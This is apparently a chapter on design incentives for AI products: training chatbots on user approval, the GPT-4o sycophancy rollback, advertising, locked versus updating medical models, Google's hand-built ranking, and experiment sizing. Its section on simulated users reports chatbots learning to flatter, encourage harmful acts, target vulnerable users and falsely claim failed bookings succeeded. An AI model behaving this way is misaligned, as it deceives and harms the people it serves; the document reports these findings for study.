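In April 2025 OpenAI added user approval to the rewards used to train GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too much. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

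OpenAI first blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published while the company was still working on fixes. Three days later, it published a more specific explanation. The GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

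That is close to what happens in Nadia's table, but it was OpenAI's early assessment. Neither account reports a test in which OpenAI removed only the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change that signal caused. The first account also mentions such ratings as one of the ways OpenAI already taught its models to follow its principles, so approval was not entirely new to the process.

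Before launch, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety checks that could block a launch focused on direct harm by malicious users, and no deployment test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results and launched it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

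The user test could hardly have caught this problem, because if people approve of flattery, a flattering model will score better on a test that counts approval.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, 24 April, and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation), and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

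The company then promised to let behavioural problems such as sycophancy block a launch, even when user tests looked good. It did not promise to stop training on approval. In its first account, it said it would instead weight long-term satisfaction heavily, which changes the objective. Long-term satisfaction may be a better proxy than an immediate click, but a user can stay satisfied for years with a chatbot that always takes their side.

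### Training a chatbot on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already reported worse behaviour in a laboratory. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones with the updated version, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

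The experiments used four settings. In one, users talked about their problems as if to a therapist, and some wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal. In another, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed and they could not see the error. The other two concerned political opinions and advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The therapy chatbot encouraged users to do what they already wanted. The booking assistant at first admitted that the tool had failed, but this earned it poor ratings, and it learned to say that the booking had gone through. The political chatbot came to agree even with extreme views.

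In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, at least for therapy. So Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with only a small share of such users. When they made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background details and behaved badly only with them. The first version of the test described these users as gullible, but the result did not depend on that wording.

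Suppose, for example, that 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable, and that 20% of them approve of sound advice while 90% approve of encouragement. Everyone else strongly prefers sound advice. Encouraging everyone would lower the chatbot's overall ratings, but encouraging only the vulnerable users would raise average approval by 1.4 percentage points without lowering approval among the rest. A company that looks at averages would see a small improvement in user satisfaction.

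When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, despite its harmful replies. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop those replies, even when the examples made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the problem was solved.

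The researchers also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it led the assistant to stop inventing bookings and instead try to talk people out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather. This is harder for a filter to catch because a remark about the weather is usually innocent.

The experiments used simulated users whom the researchers had instructed to reward bad behaviour, so they do not show how often this would happen in a real product. The models were also small and are now old, although the same thing happened with a 27-billion-parameter model. The experiments do show that training can find a minority of users who reward bad behaviour without anyone intending it to. Some of a large chatbot's users will surely reward bad advice, and 2% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in 2025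 would be 10 million.

Training on ratings from paid raters has a similar flaw, but the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general. A developer who wants to train on user approval could get some of the same protection by removing users' history and personal details from the training conversations, though the model could still learn flattery that works on nearly everyone.

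### People rate the flattering version higher

The best evidence on flattery in real conversations comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 language models thousands of requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. 2,000 of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

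The models tested are no longer current. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, lists GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 among them and says the tests ran between March and August 2025. The findings about effects on people should stay valid longer than the findings about these models.

To measure those effects, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had secretly instructed to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

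| After a flattering reply, compared with a critical one | Imagined quarrels | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering assistant more, and in the live chat and one of the imagined experiments they were 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as fair, honest or objective. Telling people a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement, so a warning label would probably not help much.

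The comparison exaggerates how much lower users would rate a sensible assistant than a flattering one. The researchers compared the flattering assistant with one told to disapprove, and anyone might rate a chatbot lower after it had condemned them for eight rounds. They had no neutral version, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. A tactful assistant that asked about the other person's side might lose much less than 9% in ratings. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologized.

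Even so, the finding is a problem for anyone who wants to leave approval out of training, because the users this protects may prefer the product without the protection. They would rate it higher, trust it more and come back more often, so the safer design would score worse on every measure of user satisfaction.

Two reasons justify overriding users' preferences here. First, people have not really chosen a flattering adviser if they believe the adviser is impartial. Cheng's participants mistook flattery for objectivity, and the students in Turkey who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did not notice that they had learned less. Second, bad advice also harms people like Nadia's sister, who never sees the conversation and cannot rate it.

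### Where approval is still useful

Ratings are still useful for finding faults. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a company that ignored millions of complaints would miss faults that no test had anticipated. A developer can have people read badly rated conversations, work out what failed and write a test for it, without rewarding the model for avoiding complaints. Withholding that reward matters because, in the booking experiment, users gave poor ratings to an honest report of an error, and training on those ratings taught the assistant to hide the error.

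The choice can also vary by task. A programmer who runs a piece of code soon knows whether it works, so a rating given afterwards is informative. Someone who rates advice about a quarrel right after receiving it knows only how it felt to read. It seems reasonable to keep ratings out of training wherever the user cannot judge the result when rating it, or where a mistake would harm someone else. That would exclude ratings of most personal advice.

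Facebook's ranking system once did something similar by boosting posts that were likely to be reshared in long chains. In ranking the rant about cyclists for Maya's feed, it would have counted both her own likely reactions and those the post might get from other people if she reshared it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from internal documents, that reducing this boost for civic and health posts had reduced the spread of false content in early tests. Facebook made the change for those two topics in the spring of 2020.

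Staff then proposed applying it more widely. According to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, was open to a test but would not launch the change if it materially reduced the company's main measure of engagement. The expected loss of engagement therefore limited the change to two topics, and divisive posts about anything else kept their advantage.

### What the companies say they leave out

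Chatbot companies' public statements about engagement are narrower than they first appear. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI says that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But the same statement says that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

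A return visit may well show that, but it is also a form of engagement, and Cheng's participants were more willing to return to the assistant that flattered them. A company could ignore time spent and still drift towards flattery by favouring versions that bring people back. OpenAI does not say whether it uses return visits in training, in launch decisions or only in business reports, and the risk differs greatly between the three.

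*Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, announces that Claude will carry no advertising. Its main argument is that adverts, even clearly separated ones, would create an incentive to optimize for how long people use Claude and how often they return, even though the best conversation might be a short one.

This commitment concerns revenue and doesn't cover which signals Anthropic uses in training, including users' ratings. The company's income comes from business contracts and subscriptions, and subscribers who stop coming back eventually cancel, so it too has a reason to care about return visits. It has less reason to want long conversations, because each message from a flat-fee subscriber adds to its costs. Anthropic also reserves the option to change the commitment and promises to explain its reasons if it does.

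In some cases, OpenAI has seen a chatbot's memory of the user make sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly. Williams and colleagues warn that a model with memory could learn harmful behaviour that appears only with one person's profile, and that a general test would never find it. Yet OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode partly by adding more personalization, including a choice of default personalities.

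Personalization is compatible with keeping approval signals out of training if users choose their own settings. Someone who selects a blunt assistant while calm has stated a preference, and the assistant can stick to it later when they would rather hear that they were right. A system that infers what they want from their reactions will learn the later preference. A builder can therefore offer settings and have the assistant remember facts while refusing to adapt its candour to the user's ratings.

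### Advertising changes the incentive

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid one. Within 200 days the adverts were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* puts the total in October at 89 countries, with more than 100,000 advertisers so far and over 1.2 billion weekly users. Revenue at that rate is less than a dollar a year per user, so advertising is not yet a reason to redesign the chatbot around attention. But advertising revenue, unlike subscription revenue, grows with the number of conversations in which an advert can appear.

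OpenAI's main safeguard is to separate adverts from answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply, while another turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching adverts and uses a language model to nominate candidates. This separation makes it less likely that an advertiser can influence a particular answer. It does not prevent OpenAI's knowledge of which conversations earn money from influencing what kind of chatbot it trains next year.

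OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announces more tools for measuring what an advert achieves. In September the company also began testing business-sponsored agents that users can talk to after clicking an advert, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. In those conversations, telling an answer from an advert depends on remembering whose agent it is.

The rules on personal data are already hard to follow. OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that during the test it matches adverts to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier interactions with adverts. Users can separately switch off the use of past chats and memory, and free-plan users can avoid adverts altogether by accepting fewer messages. But Pogorelec (2026) reported at the end of August, in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, that adverts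 depend on the current topic and not on past chats or memories. The policy may have changed after the test began, or it may differ between places or settings.

Other rules have changed. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the advertising rules between March and August, the latest of which allowed some advertisers in health and finance. This doesn't necessarily break the promise to keep adverts away from conversations about health, since a vitamin company could advertise beside a recipe.

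In March OpenAI reported that adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That is mildly reassuring about the adverts but is weak evidence about the answers, because people in Cheng's experiments trusted the assistant more when it flattered them.

### Which promises outsiders can check

| Promise | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Claude carries no adverts | Yes, by using it |
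| ChatGPT's adverts are labelled and separate from answers | Yes, by using it |
| No adverts near health or politics, or for under-18s | Partly, with many test accounts and conversations |
| Adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers | Partly, by comparing answers with adverts on and off, though small effects would be hard to find |
| Advertisers see only totals, never conversations | Partly, by buying adverts and looking at the reports |
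| OpenAI does not optimize for time spent | No, not without training and launch records |

Outsiders have started studying what they can see. Southern cites data from the company SE Ranking on how often adverts appeared in response to commercial questions. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees adverts on the free and low-cost plans. Researchers can also repeat Cheng's test on each new model to see whether it sides with the user more often than the last one did.

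However, a rise in flattery would not reveal its cause, since the model might have learned it from users' ratings, from paid raters or from the text it first imitated. A good result would not prove that a company had kept approval out of training either, as the unchanged benchmark scores in Williams's experiments show. For an auditor to check the promise, the company would have to show them the reward signals used in training, with their weights, and the measures it used to decide which version to launch. OpenAI disclosed some of each in its account of the GPT-4o update, but only after the update had gone wrong.

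## Freezing a model or writing its rules by hand

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day because it had updated the model in a distinct step and still had the previous version. A model that learns continuously changes as people use it rather than in distinct steps, so the version that gave a bad answer on Tuesday may no longer exist on Wednesday. Builders can avoid this by locking the model, as most makers of medical AI do. Google's search engineers changed their ranking system all the time, but for years they limited machine learning's role by writing most of the rules themselves.

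### What locking protects

Suppose a company sells software that warns nurses when a patient in intensive care is becoming unstable. In a trial before the launch, it caught 90% of such episodes. A year later, hospitals will still be using the version tested in the trial if the company has locked the model, but not if the model has kept learning from each hospital's patients.

Locking also makes errors reproducible. When the software misses a patient, engineers can feed the same readings into the same model, reproduce the miss and look for the cause. With a continuously learning product, they would need a saved copy of every version. If 200 hospitals each had a version that updated itself once a day, engineers would have to save 73,000 copies a year.

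A model that learns from its users also learns from those who want to mislead it, and freezing the model prevents this. People can still give a frozen model misleading inputs, and a trick that works on it will keep working until the next version.

Retraining can make a model worse even when the records are accurate. Suppose the software correctly warns about 100 patients, and prompt treatment keeps 60 of them stable. In the records, those 60 warnings look like false alarms. A model retrained on them would stop warning about the kinds of patient the warnings had helped most.

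### Why a locked model gets worse

The model stays the same while the hospital using it changes. According to a statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University, most models only approximate the true relationship between inputs and outcomes, and the best approximation depends on which inputs are common. If different inputs become common, an approximation that used to work well can fail, even though the underlying relationship is the same.

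Suppose a patient's percentage risk of a complication is the square of the level of some substance in the blood. The model can only fit a straight line, and it was trained on equal numbers of patients at levels 1, 2 and 3. Then the hospital opens a new ward and starts admitting as many patients at level 6 as at each of the other levels.

| Blood level | True risk | Locked model | Model after retraining on all four groups |
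|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.7% | −2.1% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 9% | 8.7% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 36% | 20.7% | 34.4% |

The locked model was never wrong by more than 0.7 percentage points on its original patients, but it badly underestimates the risk for the new ones. Retraining largely fixes that but makes the predictions worse for everyone else, including an impossible negative risk at level 1. A more flexible model would do better, but in general an update can raise average accuracy while harming a group that the old version served well.

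New equipment can have a similar effect. If a new analyser reads one unit too high, a patient at level 2 looks like a patient at level 3, and the locked model nearly doubles the predicted risk. A change in testing habits can also make the model less reliable. If doctors order a certain test only when they are worried, a model can learn to treat the existence of a result as a warning sign, which it no longer is once the hospital tests everyone.

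Some of these changes are gradual, but others happen in a week. *Why Robustness Is Key to Deploying AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that sudden changes can cripple a model because it often cannot detect when a proxy no longer predicts well. The maker can find out by comparing predictions with what later happened to patients, but successful treatment distorts this comparison too.

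### How the FDA lets a medical model change

In its 2019 discussion paper, the FDA contrasted locked algorithms with adaptive ones, which change their behaviour through a defined learning process. It divided that process into learning, when new data alter how the algorithm would behave, and updating, when the altered version reaches users. A model can therefore keep learning in the background while patients get the old version, and the maker can test the new version before releasing it.

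The same paper proposed letting manufacturers describe future changes in advance, in a *predetermined change control plan*. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The FDA published detailed advice two years later, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and reissued it under the same title in August 2025. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the newer version lets a manufacturer make the changes in a plan without another application once the FDA has authorized the plan, provided the manufacturer follows it exactly. Any other significant change still needs a new application.

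A plan has three parts. The first describes each change, the second sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release it, and the third weighs its benefits and risks. In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These might include retraining on new data, accepting images from another make of scanner, or adapting the product to a particular group of patients. The product must keep its original intended use.

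The guidance does not require manufacturers to lock a model. They must specify whether people or software will make the changes, whether every hospital will get the same version, and how often updates will come. The agency will consider fully automatic updates, but it warns that they add complexity and suggests firm limits on what they may change. Even then, the manufacturer must include the tests and pass marks in the plan from the start. Under these rules, a "continuously learning" device would resemble a rapid series of small locked versions.

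A device that departs from the plan generally counts as adulterated and misbranded under federal law, and the FDA can have it seized.

Regulators were still developing guidance on AI medical devices in 2026. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, by the professional society RAPS, reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalized a document on how agencies can adopt predetermined change control plans. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after they go on sale. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Generative AI makes a device harder to freeze, because the device may run on another company's language model. The device's maker can freeze its own software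 but needs the supplier to keep the old model available.

### One plan, step by step

The FDA illustrates its guidance with a fictional product for intensive care. The software monitors a patient's heart trace, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so any used here are invented.

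The plan allows only retraining on the same kinds of readings. A new version must raise significantly fewer false alarms than the original, and its *sensitivity*, the share of real episodes it catches, must be no more than 3 percentage points lower. The manufacturer sets aside 1,000 recorded episodes for the test from hospitals that contributed no training data.

Suppose the original catches 900 of these episodes and the retrained version catches 890. The new version misses 40 that the original caught and catches 30 that the original missed. Allowing for chance, its true sensitivity is probably between 2.6 points lower and 0.6 points higher than the original's, so it passes. With only 250 episodes and the same proportions, its sensitivity could be as much as 4.3 points lower, and the new version would fail. A manufacturer with little test data can therefore rarely prove that an update is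 safe.

| What the manufacturer finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms, and sensitivity within the limit | Releases the new version, updates the label and tells users |
| The new version fails the test | Records the failure and does not release it; may test again only if the cause has nothing to do with the plan |
| The new version can also predict instability before it begins | Applies for a new authorization before selling it for that purpose |
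| The released version performs badly in hospitals | Restores the previous version, if the plan includes a rule for this |

In the third case the software has improved, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions of the future, so the manufacturer cannot advertise the new ability until the FDA reviews it.

The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with the original as well as with the version just before it. If each version were compared only with the one before it, five updates that each lost 2 percentage points of sensitivity could all pass, given enough test cases, and together lower sensitivity from 90% to 80%.

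Repeated testing can make a model look better than it is, because the version with the highest score probably also had good luck. The highest-scoring of many chatbot replies disappoints for the same reason. Suppose the manufacturer trains 20 equally good versions, and luck moves each test result independently by about 1 point. The best result will be about 1.9 points too high. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers how they will keep developers from learning about the test data when they use it more than once. It also asks what will prevent anyone from maliciously adding or deleting data.

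### How far Google built its ranking by hand

A search engine can't be frozen for long, because new pages and new questions appear every day. It scores each page on many *signals*, such as how well the page's words match the query, and combines the scores into a total, much as a ranked feed adds up its weighted predictions. Google could have trained one model to do all of this, but it chose to have people write the rules.

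Linden (2008), in *Machines versus humans at Google*, quotes Anand Rajaraman's account of what he learned from Google's Peter Norvig. Google's best machine-learned search model was as good as its hand-tuned formula on the company's own measures of quality, and sometimes better, but Google still used the formula. Norvig suggested two reasons. The experts who had written the formula believed they could do better than a learned model, and the search team worried that a learned model might make catastrophic errors on searches very unlike its training data.

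Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president, gave another reason when he testified in the antitrust case *United States v. Google* in October 2023 (The Capitol Forum, 2023). He said that in its early years the company held a "deeply philosophical position" that it had to understand in detail how its systems worked, because things reliably went wrong and engineers wanted to trace each failure to its cause. The worry in 2008 was that a learned model would fail more badly. Nayak's argument is about repairing failures afterwards, so it holds even if the hand-built system fails just as often.

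The most specific account comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), call notes that became a court exhibit. Kim said Google's engineers had hand-crafted almost every signal so that they would know what to fix if anything broke. The exceptions were RankBrain and DeepRank, which are based on neural networks. He contrasted this approach with Microsoft's complex learned systems, which he considered hard to repair.

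Most of Google's "hand-crafted" signals are still partly fitted to data, however. Kim described engineers who look at the data, choose a curve and work out where its threshold should be. Occasionally they pick the midpoint themselves, but for most signals they fit the curve with a regression, a standard statistical method, using data such as page content, clicks and human ratings. According to trial slides from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), Navboost, a signal based on past clicks, also has functions whose parameters Google learned by trying to maximize human raters' scores. Google's engineers chose the inputs and the shape of each rule, and often used data to set the numbers, but they declined to use a single learned model whose inner workings nobody could read.

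Both men also had reasons to emphasize certain facts. In 2023 Google stood to benefit from showing that its success came from innovation and that its newer models needed less and less user data. By 2025 it was resisting proposals to make it share data with competitors. Kim spoke with the company's lawyers on the call, and he stressed how much work the signals had taken and how easily a rival could copy them. Still, the two accounts agree on how the system worked and why, and Norvig had described a hand-tuned formula long before the case.

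### Finding a fault in a readable ranking

Nayak demonstrated the benefit in another call with an expert witness (U.S. Department of Justice, *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak*, 2025). He opened an internal tool that lists each search result's score on every main signal and can compare any two results. The engineers had also built the signals so that a higher value always moves a page's ranking in the same direction.

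Suppose a useless page ranks above a good one, and the tool gives these invented scores.

| Signal | Useless page | Good page |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the query | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Page quality | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Past clicks | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Language model | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Total | 12.5 | 11.5 |

An engineer can see that the useless page is ahead only because of its clicks, and can check whether someone has faked them. Halving the weight on clicks would put the good page ahead, by 10.25 to 9.75, but the engineer would first have to test how the change affected other searches. If a single neural network scored the pages, the engineer would see only the two totals.

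Nayak gave an example of such a repair. An early signal compared how often people clicked a link with how often Google showed it. People click the first result partly because it comes first, so the signal favoured whichever link was already at the top and would have kept it there. A Google engineer found the bias and corrected for position.

Nayak said that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, because people can easily manipulate them and they are a poor proxy for a good experience. Google's Navboost system still uses 13 months of clicks, but they are one signal among more than 100, which limits the damage that fake clicks can do.

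Human ratings are Google's other main proxy, and the company optimizes for them directly, a practice described as "teaching to the test" in the slides from the U.S. Department of Justice. According to the slides, Google's lead over Microsoft's Bing was smaller than the ratings suggested, because Google trained its systems on such ratings and Bing did not. Engineers can evidently overoptimize even hand-built rules when they tune them to a score.

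### What language models changed

Google began using machine learning much more heavily in 2015, when it introduced RankBrain. Nayak called RankBrain the biggest single improvement to search that he could remember, and DeepRank, which uses a language model called BERT, the biggest since. In 2008 Google had lost little by keeping the formula, since the learned model was only sometimes better. Once neural networks could handle the meaning of a sentence, search would have been much worse without them.

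Google compromised by adding the models' outputs to the ranking as extra signals. According to Fortune (2023), Nayak said that no large model controls the entire ranking, and that it would be risky for any company to leave everything to deep learning. Engineers could still see how much a model had contributed to a page's score, though not why. They then tried to recover some of the explanation with a version of DeepRank that, according to Kim, splits the language model's output into more transparent components. Nayak reported that combining such components with the traditional signals gave better results.

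The fear from 2008 persists. RankEmbed, another learned signal, finds pages close in meaning to the query. According to a 2025 court document reported by Search Engine Roundtable, one version was trained on human ratings and 70 days of search logs. Nayak said in court that this version had particularly helped with rare queries. The notes of his later call describe RankEmbed as very fast and good on common queries, but sometimes poor on rare ones. Both can be true if RankEmbed improves a ranking when many other signals can correct it, but does less well alone.

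This distinction is important for AI answers. The same notes cite a system called FastSearch as evidence of RankEmbed's quality, and Google uses FastSearch to find pages on which its Gemini app can base answers. The user then reads text written by a language model instead of a list of links. If the answer is wrong, the search may have found bad pages or Gemini may have misinterpreted good ones, and a table of ranking scores can reveal only the first problem. In January 2025, Google was already rethinking search from the ground up, with a larger role for language models. Nayak's assurance that the company does not hand over the whole ranking predates that.

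### Choosing between locked, scheduled and continuous

CSET considers continual updating most suitable where new data arrive constantly and no single decision has high stakes, as in web search, speech recognition and machine translation. If a translation system gets slightly worse for an hour, little harm is done, and the next update can correct it. An intensive-care alarm meets neither condition, because the episodes it must detect are rare and missing one can be fatal.

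The supply of test cases also limits how often a builder can update safely. The test in the plan above needed about 1,000 confirmed episodes. If the participating hospitals record 200 a month, collecting enough for a new test takes five months, so the manufacturer can properly test about two updates a year. To update more often, it would have to reuse old cases or run tests too small to detect a serious loss. A search engine gets enough queries for a new test every day, although it still needs people to rate the results.

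Scheduled updates suit most systems where mistakes are serious and conditions change over months or years. Freezing a model permanently makes sense only if the inputs are very stable, or if nobody can collect reliable data on outcomes to learn from. Continuous learning needs quick and trustworthy feedback, and users who gain nothing by corrupting it. Even then, the builder should keep old versions and set a rule for restoring them.

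A builder who is unsure about locking a model can let a copy keep learning in the background while users get the locked version. Running both on the same new cases shows how much accuracy is lost by locking the model, and no user depends on the untested copy. The builder has no reason to update yet if the gap is still negligible after six months. If it is growing, the copy is already a candidate for the next version.

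## Measuring what the choice costs

A builder can compare two versions of a medical alarm by running both on the same cases. This doesn't work for a feed, a chatbot or a course, because what people do depends on which version they get. For these, the builder has to give the two versions to different people at random and wait for the results.

### What to compare, and on which outcomes

Suppose the recipe app has 5 million users, and its makers want to know what they would lose by listing recipes newest first instead of ranking them for each person. Ideally, they would compare two versions that differ only in this way, but companies rarely manage that. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, several platforms keep some users on chronological feeds for the long term, but those feeds usually retain filters for quality and variety. The ranked feeds also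 use much more than predicted engagement, so the comparison measures the combined effect of removing several parts of the ranking system.

The recipe app could add a third group that sees the most popular recipes, in the same order for everyone. If this group does as well as the personalized one, the app can drop personalization with little loss, and any shortfall in the newest-first group comes from ignoring popularity.

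Engagement alone is a poor outcome measure. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when Microsoft once deliberately made Bing's search results worse, people put more effort into rewording their searches, gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A company that only counted searches might have mistaken the extra ones for an improvement.

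The recipe app's makers could record whether people still use the app after six months, what they spend, how often they complain and whether they cook anything. They should name one main outcome before the test starts. If they check twenty unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, they can expect one false alarm on average, even if the two versions are equally good.

Researchers can also measure what a product is worth to its users. Since 2013 Facebook has kept 0.5% of its users free of adverts in the main feed. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues offered 53,083 users, some with adverts and some without, a random sum from $5 to $100 to give up Facebook for a month. A small random share of those who accepted received a real offer. The median value users placed on a month of Facebook was $31.95 without adverts and $31.04 with them, a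 difference that could easily be chance. The study would probably have detected a gap of $3.18, so adverts seem to reduce Facebook's value to users by less than about a tenth. The two groups of respondents may not be quite comparable, because 3.1% of the people invited in the group without adverts completed the survey, against 2.4% in the other group.

### How many users the test needs

The required sample size depends on the smallest effect that would change the decision. With n people in each group and outcomes measured in standard deviations, the difference between the two group averages varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(2/n), called the standard error. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. For the test to reach significance 80% of the time, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in total. Setting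 the effect d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7/d², or roughly 16/d², people per group.

| Smallest effect to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 400 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,600 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,400 |
| 0.02 SD | 40,000 |
| 0.01 SD | 160,000 |

If half of the recipe app's users are still active after six months, this yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. An effect of 0.02 SD is then a fall from 50% to 49%, which means the app would lose 50,000 of its 5 million users. The makers need 40,000 people in each group to detect this reliably.

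The test needs fewer people if everyone outside it serves as the comparison group. The average of a very large group hardly varies by chance, so the test group needs only about 8/d² people, or 20,000 for the same effect.

Wellbeing and political attitudes are harder to study. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, ranking changes typically shift such outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) after one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.02 SD takes 80,000 completed surveys in total, so at a 3% response rate, the company has to invite nearly 2.7 million people.

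A result of "no significant difference" means little without this calculation. If the recipe app's test finds no difference at all with 40,000 people per group, the makers can rule out a loss larger than about 0.7 percentage points. With 400 per group, they could not rule out a loss of almost 7 points.

### When to stop

The makers should fix the end date in advance. If they check the results every week for ten weeks and stop as soon as a difference is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% for a single check to about 19% overall. If they want the option of stopping early, they can require significance at about the 1% level at each of the ten checks, which brings the overall risk back to roughly 5%.

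Companies are more likely to lose patience with restraint when it looks expensive. It helps to have separate rules for when harm to users and lost business should stop a test. A jump in complaints about food poisoning, for example, should end the test that day. For lost engagement or revenue, the company can agree beforehand on how much it is willing to lose and continue until it reaches that limit, because an early loss may not last.

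### Losses that fade and losses that grow

Most company experiments last two weeks or less. Participants at a workshop that Sigerson and colleagues held with 26 experts said that a ranking change can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect builds up along a simple exponential curve with that half-life, a test detects the following shares of the eventual effect.

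| Length of test | Share of the eventual effect |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 15% |
| 2 weeks | 27% |
| 1 month | 50% |
| 3 months | 88% |
| 6 months | 98% |

Some effects take even longer to appear. From 2014 to 2016 the internet radio service Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to different amounts of advertising, from an average of 2.7 adverts an hour to 5.0. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that each extra advert per hour had reduced listening by 2.1% by the end of the 21 months. The effect grew for 12 to 15 months, and a test of one or two months could have understated it by a factor of three. Only about 18% of the decline came from less listening on the days people used Pandora, which a short test can measure well. Most of it came from people who listened on fewer days or left altogether, and a short test gives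 them little time to do so.

*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that in a later Pandora experiment with over 7 million users, listening took more than a year to stabilize, while subscriptions took less than six months.

An early effect can also shrink or change direction, as in cases from Sigerson and colleagues and from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*.

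| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest added alert badges | Daily users up 7% | Up 2.5% |
| Facebook dropped some quality signals from its ranking for a test group | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Lower activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Up after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent down | Up after a year |

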